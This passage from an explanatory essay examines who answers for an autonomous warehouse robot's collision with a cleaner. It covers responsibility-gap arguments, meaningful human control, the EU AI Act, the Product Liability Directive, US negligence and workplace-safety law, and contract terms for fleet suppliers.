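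An auditor could test several statements in the companies' letters to Senator Markey in the same way. Waymo says that if one assistance centre fails, its system automatically moves the work to another, and that its cars can find a place to pull over when they lose contact. Zoox says it makes fewer robotaxis available when its assistants get too busy. The auditor could disconnect a Waymo centre during a quiet hour and publish the longest wait for assistance, or simulate a rush and measure when Zoox starts reducing service.

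### Trade secrets and outside access

Waymo declined to give the senator its incident logs, operating manuals and detailed staffing ratios. Like the other six companies, it also withheld its intervention rates. It argued that disclosure could reveal its engineering progress and growth plans to competitors and create a national security risk. It also objected to putting such information, without legal protection, in a letter that the senator might publish.

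Some of these concerns are reasonable. A manual that describes how staff regain control of a fleet could help an intruder, and a supplier could train its software only for the test scenes on a published list. These are reasons not to publish certain details, but they don't justify withholding those details from a regulator or an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

Secrecy also prevents other companies from learning from a failure. Koopman considers such learning a major benefit of the NTSB's investigation, because the agency's recommendations can reach the whole industry even if Waymo repairs its own cars first.

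The example warehouse could divide the information by who needs it. Its workers and the public would get the claims, the software version, the number of trials, the measured results and every failed test. An auditor would see the logs and run the software on the supplier's computers, without taking a copy. The regulator could demand all of it. From the published results, a competitor would learn that the fleet took eight seconds to stop after a network failure, which reveals very little about how the software plans a route.

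## Deciding who answers for what the fleet does

An investigator with full access to the records can establish what happened in aisle 14. The coordinator proposed reopening the aisle because of an old image with a new time stamp, a supervisor approved the proposal, and robot 118 hit a cleaner. Deciding who is responsible is harder, partly because "responsible" has at least four meanings.

Causing harm is the broadest kind of responsibility. The robot caused the injury, and so did the supervisor's approval, the faulty time stamp and the person who dropped the bottle of oil. Blame is narrower because it requires doing something wrong without a good excuse. A picker whose hand slipped helped to cause the collision but probably isn't to blame for it.

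Someone can owe compensation without being to blame, as when an employer's insurance pays for an injury nobody could have prevented. The fourth meaning is owing an explanation. The fleet operator should tell the cleaner what happened even if the operator did nothing wrong, and misleading people about an accident is a separate wrong. Cruise's $500,000 criminal fine was for a false report, not for injuring the pedestrian.

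The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew similar distinctions in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), using the example of a drunken captain who lost his ship. These distinctions matter for robot fleets because the best-known argument that nobody is responsible for a learning machine is mainly about blame.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Robert Sparrow (2007) made a related argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*.

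The faulty time stamp is a poor test of their view, because it was an ordinary software mistake. Suppose instead that the image was new, the cleaner was kneeling beside a shelf, and the image model classified the aisle as empty. The model had learned from a million photographs, and no engineer wrote a rule that led to this error. The argument then goes:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
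2. Nobody had enough control over the model's answer to this image, and nobody could have foreseen it.
3. The software can't be to blame either.
4. Therefore nobody is to blame.

Matthias thought that programmers give up control as a machine's behaviour comes to depend on what it learns. He thought society would have to either stop using such machines or accept a gap in responsibility for what they do.

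Sparrow considered who could answer for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. Blaming the programmers may be unfair if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong target, and an autonomous system can make choices they didn't intend. Blaming the commanding officer is unfair if the officer couldn't control the weapon's choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths. That conclusion doesn't carry over directly to a warehouse, where societies already accept that some accidents lead to compensation without blame.

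#### What people need to foresee

The argument is most convincing if blame requires foreseeing the particular mistake, but people usually require less. A drunk driver is to blame for driving even though they can't foresee which pedestrian they will hit.

Suppose the coordinator proposes reopening an aisle 1,200 times a year, and a person is still inside in 60 of those cases. If tests show that the image model misses one person in 20, the company can expect about three dangerous proposals a year. That is enough reason to require another check, even though the company doesn't know when those proposals will come. If it doesn't require one, the managers who put the system into use are to blame for accepting the risk. The same reasoning applies to maintenance, for example if staff ignored reports that the model had begun to miss more people.

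This reply holds only if someone knew about the weakness or had a fair chance to find it. If thorough tests had shown no problem with kneeling people and the other safeguards were sound, using the system may have been reasonable. A defender of the responsibility gap could argue that a human guard who overlooked the cleaner would probably have been careless, so replacing the guard with software would have left the danger in place with nobody to blame for it.

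Some cases of this kind probably remain, but they are rarer than the argument implies. Deploying a system whose error rate nobody can estimate is also a choice, and the people who make it can be to blame.

#### Duties that come with a job

A person can also take on a duty without controlling every decision that affects it. The warehouse's safety manager, for instance, may have agreed to keep robots out of aisles where people are working. The manager doesn't choose the routes, but can require a radio call before an aisle reopens and refuse a software update that hasn't passed its tests.

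If a robot enters an occupied aisle, the manager has to explain what they did to prevent it, but they aren't necessarily to blame. A manager who carried out the tests and acted on the warnings may have done the job well and still had an accident.

The main risk is that companies give people duties without the power to fulfil them. If only the chief executive can delay an update, it isn't fair to hold the safety manager accountable for installing it.

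#### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for human control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires that its actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts that they may have to answer for its effects.

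Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A fence that reliably keeps robots away from people can do more for tracking than a supervisor's approval.

In aisle 14, the relevant reason was that robots shouldn't enter while someone was working there. The coordinator failed the tracking condition because it reacted to an old image instead of the actual aisle. The supervisor approved the reopening without knowing that the server could send old images with new time stamps, so her name in the record doesn't satisfy the tracing condition. An engineer who understood the server and had accepted responsibility for its restarts might satisfy it.

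These conditions are more useful for designing a fleet than for assigning blame after an accident. If no suitable person exists, the tracing condition fails, which confirms the responsibility gap but doesn't fill it. The tracking condition also leaves room for disagreement about whose reasons count. A manager may want the aisle open quickly while the cleaner wants more time, and the designers have to decide in advance that the cleaner's safety comes first.

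### Many contributors and one convenient person

Several people had some control over what led to the collision in aisle 14, which is the opposite of the problem Matthias described. One engineer configured the server, another allowed the coordinator to accept the server's images, and a manager designed the approval procedure. Each can say that the accident wouldn't have happened if somebody else had done their job.

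When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to find anyone whose share seems large enough for blame. Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. One response is to hold the organisation as a whole responsible, because it can pay compensation and change its procedures. But this can let individuals escape blame for serious carelessness, so investigators should still ask who knew about the problem and could have acted.

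People often avoid this work by blaming whoever was closest. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a 2019 paper quoted by The Straits Times, she writes that the human in a complex automated system "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails.

The warehouse supervisor is an obvious person to hold accountable. Her approval was the last human action before the collision, it has her name on it, and she took only four seconds to give it. The remote assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin could end up in the same position.

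The 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, shows how hard these cases are to judge. Prosecutors didn't charge the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of drivers and its failure to do enough about their tendency to stop paying attention. Blaming the driver was partly fair, but it left out the company's responsibility for giving her a boring task and failing to check on her.

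Accident investigators sometimes use a substitution test to decide whether a worker's action was unreasonable. The warehouse could show the same screen to ten other trained supervisors, under the same time pressure and without telling them what happened. If nine approve the reopening, disciplining the original supervisor would leave the problem in place. If nine instead call the cleaner first because the procedure requires it, the original supervisor bears more responsibility.

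### Who answers for the collision in aisle 14

To divide responsibility, investigators need a few facts that aren't in the timeline. Suppose the integrator installed the image server, and the coordinator supplier wrote the software that checks its images. The fleet operator designed the approval procedure and employs both the supervisor and the cleaner.

| Party | What it controlled | What it knew or should have known | What it should have recorded | What it should answer for |
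|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Brakes, scanner and onboard speed limits | Oil greatly increases the stopping distance | Speed, braking and scanner data | Whether it gave clear limits for wet or oily floors |
| Coordinator supplier | Image checks and the rule for proposing a reopening | Servers can send old images, and people don't disappear from an aisle | Inputs, versions and confidence | Accepting a copy of an old image, and losing track of a person |
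| Integrator | Server configuration and time stamps | A server may restart during a shift | Settings and restart tests | The wrong time stamp, and any failure to test a restart |
| Fleet operator | Procedures, training, staffing and speed limits | Cleaners work in closed aisles, and the approval screen uses the coordinator's images | Approvals, training and earlier faults | An approval step that wasn't an independent check |
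| Supervisor | One approval | The screen showed a dry, empty aisle | Her decision and what was on the screen | Explaining what she did, with little or no blame |
| Cleaner | Her own position and work | The aisle was closed to robots | Nothing | Nothing, unless she ignored a safety rule she knew about |

The integrator made the mistake that started this chain of events, but that doesn't make it the only party to blame. The coordinator supplier and the operator should both have had safeguards against bad images. The robot maker has the strongest defence if its manual gave a lower speed limit for oily floors.

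The table would change with different facts. If the integrator had warned the operator about the time stamps a month earlier, the operator would bear more of the blame. If the supervisor had ignored an instruction to call the cleaner, she would bear some too.

### Does a central coordinator make this easier?

When a fleet is centrally coordinated, investigators know where to start, because one program chose the route, one supplier wrote that program, and one log should contain the decision. If 200 robots had negotiated their routes with one another, investigators might have to combine dozens of logs from several manufacturers.

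The decision can still be hard to trace, because each route depends on the others. The coordinator sent robot 118 through aisle 14 because aisle 15 would have taken 12 seconds longer. Suppose aisle 15 was slow because robot 70 had broken down there, and it broke down because a mechanic forgot to replace a worn wheel. Without the mechanic's mistake, robot 118 would have gone another way and the cleaner wouldn't have been hurt.

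The mechanic helped cause the collision but shouldn't have to answer for it. Replacing worn wheels is meant to prevent breakdowns and loss of control, and keeping robots out of occupied aisles was other people's job. Investigators can set aside many of the causes by asking which duties were supposed to prevent this kind of harm.

A single decision point can also make responsibility look simpler than it is. The coordinator is a program, and its supplier may not have chosen its priorities. If the operator told it to treat every late order as an emergency, the operator should answer for the resulting risks. Central coordination makes the decision easier to find, but the log also has to record who set the goals, limits and inputs behind it.

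### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" systems. A coordinator can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a machine, or because of how a company uses it, for example to manage workers. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk as products or parts of products.

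Three sets of duties are especially relevant to fleets:

- **Logging.** The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the article doesn't list what a fleet's decision record should contain.
- **Human oversight.** Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the design must let people notice unexpected behaviour, override the system and bring it to a halt in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.
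- **Use.** The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use a system. They have to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must keep logs under their control for at least six months and tell workers about the system before using it at work. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must report this and suspend its use.

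A stop button alone wouldn't meet the oversight requirement. The supervisor in aisle 14 could reject the reopening, but she couldn't tell from her screen that the image was old.

#### How the law treats machinery

The three articles won't apply directly to a coordinator that is high-risk only because it is part of a machine. The European Union moved the Machinery Regulation to a list of product laws for which most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly. That list already included laws covering cars and aircraft.

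The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules, such as those on logging and human oversight, and must also cover the manufacturer's quality management, log storage, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

The additions don't have to reflect Article 26, so for a warehouse fleet, the new machinery rules may have no direct counterpart to its duties to appoint competent overseers, suspend a risky system and inform workers. Employers still have duties under workplace-safety law, but that law wasn't written for a coordinator that reopens aisles by itself.

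#### When a coordinator counts as high-risk

The coordinator would normally have to be a safety component to be high-risk as part of a machine. The omnibus excludes software used only for purposes such as efficiency or convenience, as long as its failure wouldn't endanger anyone. A supplier might call its coordinator a route optimiser and argue that the robots' own brakes keep people safe. The collision in aisle 14 is a strong counterexample, because the cleaner was injured even though the scanner and brakes worked.

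A safety component is high-risk only if the product also needs an independent safety assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires one for certain safety components with self-evolving behaviour. A coordinator that interprets images but never changes after installation might therefore fall outside the high-risk category, even though its mistakes can hurt people.

A system can also fall into that category because it manages workers. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance gives the example of a logistics scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality and other behaviour, then gives the best shifts to the highest scorers. That scheduler is high-risk, but a system that tracks parcels and only alerts an employee to routing errors is not.

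The warehouse's coordinator would probably be high-risk if it gave urgent orders to the pickers with the best performance scores. Logging, human oversight and the deployer's duties would then apply directly from December 2027. Sending the nearest cleaner to a spill probably wouldn't make it high-risk, because that choice depends on her location and not on her behaviour or personal characteristics. The operator should check again before using the fleet's records to evaluate staff, since this could change the software's legal status even if the software stays the same.

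Systems in use before the relevant date don't have to meet the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, with exceptions for public authorities. The European Union applies this exemption to the type and model, so a supplier can keep selling new copies of an unchanged older system. A company that updates its coordinator every month will have to judge when those updates amount to a significant change.

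### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The AI Act regulates systems before and during use, but an injured person needs a different law to claim compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if nobody was careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must adopt it in national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Older products remain under the previous directive of 1985.

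The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a robot or in the cloud. The cleaner could therefore claim against the coordinator's supplier as well as the makers of physical parts. She would have to prove that she was injured and that a defect caused the injury. The fleet operator couldn't use the directive to recover lost sales or the cost of repairing robots used only for business.

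A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider the product's ability to learn and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. The directive's introduction also addresses the responsibility gap, stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The law can therefore assign the cost of a learned mistake without deciding whether anyone is to blame.

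Manufacturers still have defences. A supplier isn't liable if it proves that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available couldn't have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. A supplier would struggle to use it for the time stamp defect, since one restart test would have revealed the problem.

#### Which company counts as the manufacturer

A robot maker is liable for a defective component that it supplied or allowed others to connect. But the European Union says that making a connection technically possible doesn't amount to consent. The VDA 5050 standard lets coordinators and robots from different companies work together. So a robot maker that merely supports the standard probably hasn't agreed to answer for every coordinator that uses it, but one that sells its robots together with a particular coordinator has probably agreed to answer for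 that coordinator.

A warehouse that only uses a purchased fleet isn't a manufacturer, but it can become one by developing a coordinator for its own use, as Amazon does, or by substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control. Reprogramming shelf-carrying robots to transport people would clearly be a substantial modification if the original risk assessment hadn't considered that use. Changing an alarm threshold within the range given in the manual probably wouldn't count.

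Suppose a court finds that defects in the server and the coordinator both caused the cleaner's injury and awards her €300,000. She can claim the full amount from either manufacturer. If the coordinator supplier pays and its contract makes the integrator responsible for 60 percent, the supplier can try to recover €180,000. If the integrator is bankrupt, the supplier bears that loss and the cleaner keeps her compensation. Someone else's mistake doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes her, even if it contributed to the accident, but a court may reduce the amount if she was negligent.

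#### Getting the evidence

An injured cleaner can't be expected to explain how an image model works. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which may include new documents compiled from existing data, such as a readable timeline. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

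If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product lacks legally required logging or breaks another mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury the claimant suffered. The court can also presume a defect, or the defect's link to the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

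In a fleet case, the cleaner may sue the supplier while the operator holds the coordinator's logs on its own servers. The directive's disclosure duty applies to the defendant and leaves evidence held by third parties to national law, so she may need another legal route to the most important records.

Deleting evidence after the AI Act's six months is also risky for the operator, because claims under the directive can generally concern products sold up to ten years earlier, or up to 25 years earlier for injuries whose symptoms appear slowly.

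### The position in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act for private warehouse fleets. Responsibility depends mainly on state laws about negligence, defective products and injuries at work, and on federal workplace-safety rules. State laws differ, so a claim that succeeds in one state may fail in another.

#### Negligence and injuries at work

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care to avoid harming others. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed one way to judge this as a comparison:

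failure to take a precaution is negligent if burden < probability × loss

In the warehouse, calling a cleaner before each of the year's 1,200 reopenings would take 30 seconds per call, or ten hours in total, which costs $400 at $40 an hour. If the calls prevent one $300,000 injury every ten years, they avoid an average loss of $30,000 a year, so leaving them out would look careless. Courts don't always weigh costs against expected losses this way, and people can disagree about how to put a price on an injury, but the comparison shows why it is hard to justify skipping a cheap safeguard.

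The cleaner often couldn't sue her own employer for this carelessness. In most states, workers' compensation pays for an injured employee's medical treatment and part of their lost wages without proof of fault. In return, the employee generally gives up the right to sue the employer. The cleaner could usually still sue other companies, such as the one that supplied the coordinator. If she worked for an outside cleaning firm, she might be able to sue the warehouse company too.

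#### Defective products

American product law commonly distinguishes manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law, classifies a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unsafe. The cleaner could argue that the coordinator should have rejected an image identical to one it had received 11 minutes earlier.

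Courts have disagreed about whether software sold separately counts as a product. The question is easier when a robot arrives with the software installed than when the coordinator runs as an online service. If a court decides that the coordinator is a service, an injured person may have to prove that the supplier was negligent.

She may find it easier than a European claimant to obtain the operator's logs. Parties to a federal lawsuit can demand relevant documents from each other and use subpoenas to get them from outsiders. The rule on lost electronic records is less favourable to her, though. A federal judge can tell a jury to presume that lost records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to keep the other side from using them.

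#### Workplace-safety rules

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA, which enforces the Act, has no standard specifically for robots, so its inspectors can use this general duty along with rules on subjects such as machine guarding and industrial trucks.

An OSHA policy from 1999 also lets inspectors cite more than one employer on a site, including the one that created a hazard and the one whose workers were exposed to it. So an integrator with staff in the warehouse might be cited along with the operator. A citation can bring a fine and an order to remove the hazard, but it doesn't compensate the cleaner.

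### Assigning duties before the robots arrive

The companies can prevent some of these disputes by agreeing on their duties in a contract before the fleet starts work. Once its main duties apply, the European Union's AI Act will require a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk AI system and the companies that supply parts of it, such as an AI model. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to follow the law. The rule exempts most free open-source components, and it won't apply directly to a coordinator that is high-risk only as part of a machine.

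For the example warehouse, a useful contract would go further and name the evidence that shows each duty was done:

| Duty | Responsible party | Term in the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Keep image times correct | Integrator | Test a server restart before opening and after every change to the server |
| Reject old or repeated images | Coordinator supplier | Provide test results for each software version |
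| Check how the products work together | Integrator, with one named engineer | Repeat the fleet tests before the operator accepts the system |
| Make approvals independent | Fleet operator | Require a radio call or a worker's inspection before an aisle reopens |
| Report known faults | Every company | Warn the others within 24 hours if a fault could hurt someone |
| Preserve evidence | Fleet operator and coordinator supplier | Copy the logs before a restart, and keep each software version for ten years |
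| Explain an accident | Fleet operator | Give the injured person a first account within three days and correct it as facts emerge |

The third duty is the easiest to forget, because each supplier can test its own product while nobody is responsible for the connection between the products. The old image passed from the server to the coordinator through that connection.

The contract can also divide the cost of compensation and require each company to carry insurance, but it can't take away the cleaner's rights under the European directive. The European Union does let a manufacturer agree not to recover compensation from a small company whose software it builds into its product. That may help the small company survive a large claim, but the operator should then check that the manufacturer can afford to pay.

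Payment terms need as much attention as the list of duties. If the supplier loses money for every minute the fleet stands still, it has a reason to discourage supervisors from stopping robots. The contract should exempt safety stops from those penalties, even if they turn out to have been unnecessary. The operator should likewise promise not to discipline supervisors for stopping the fleet in good faith or for approving a reopening based on false information they could not check.
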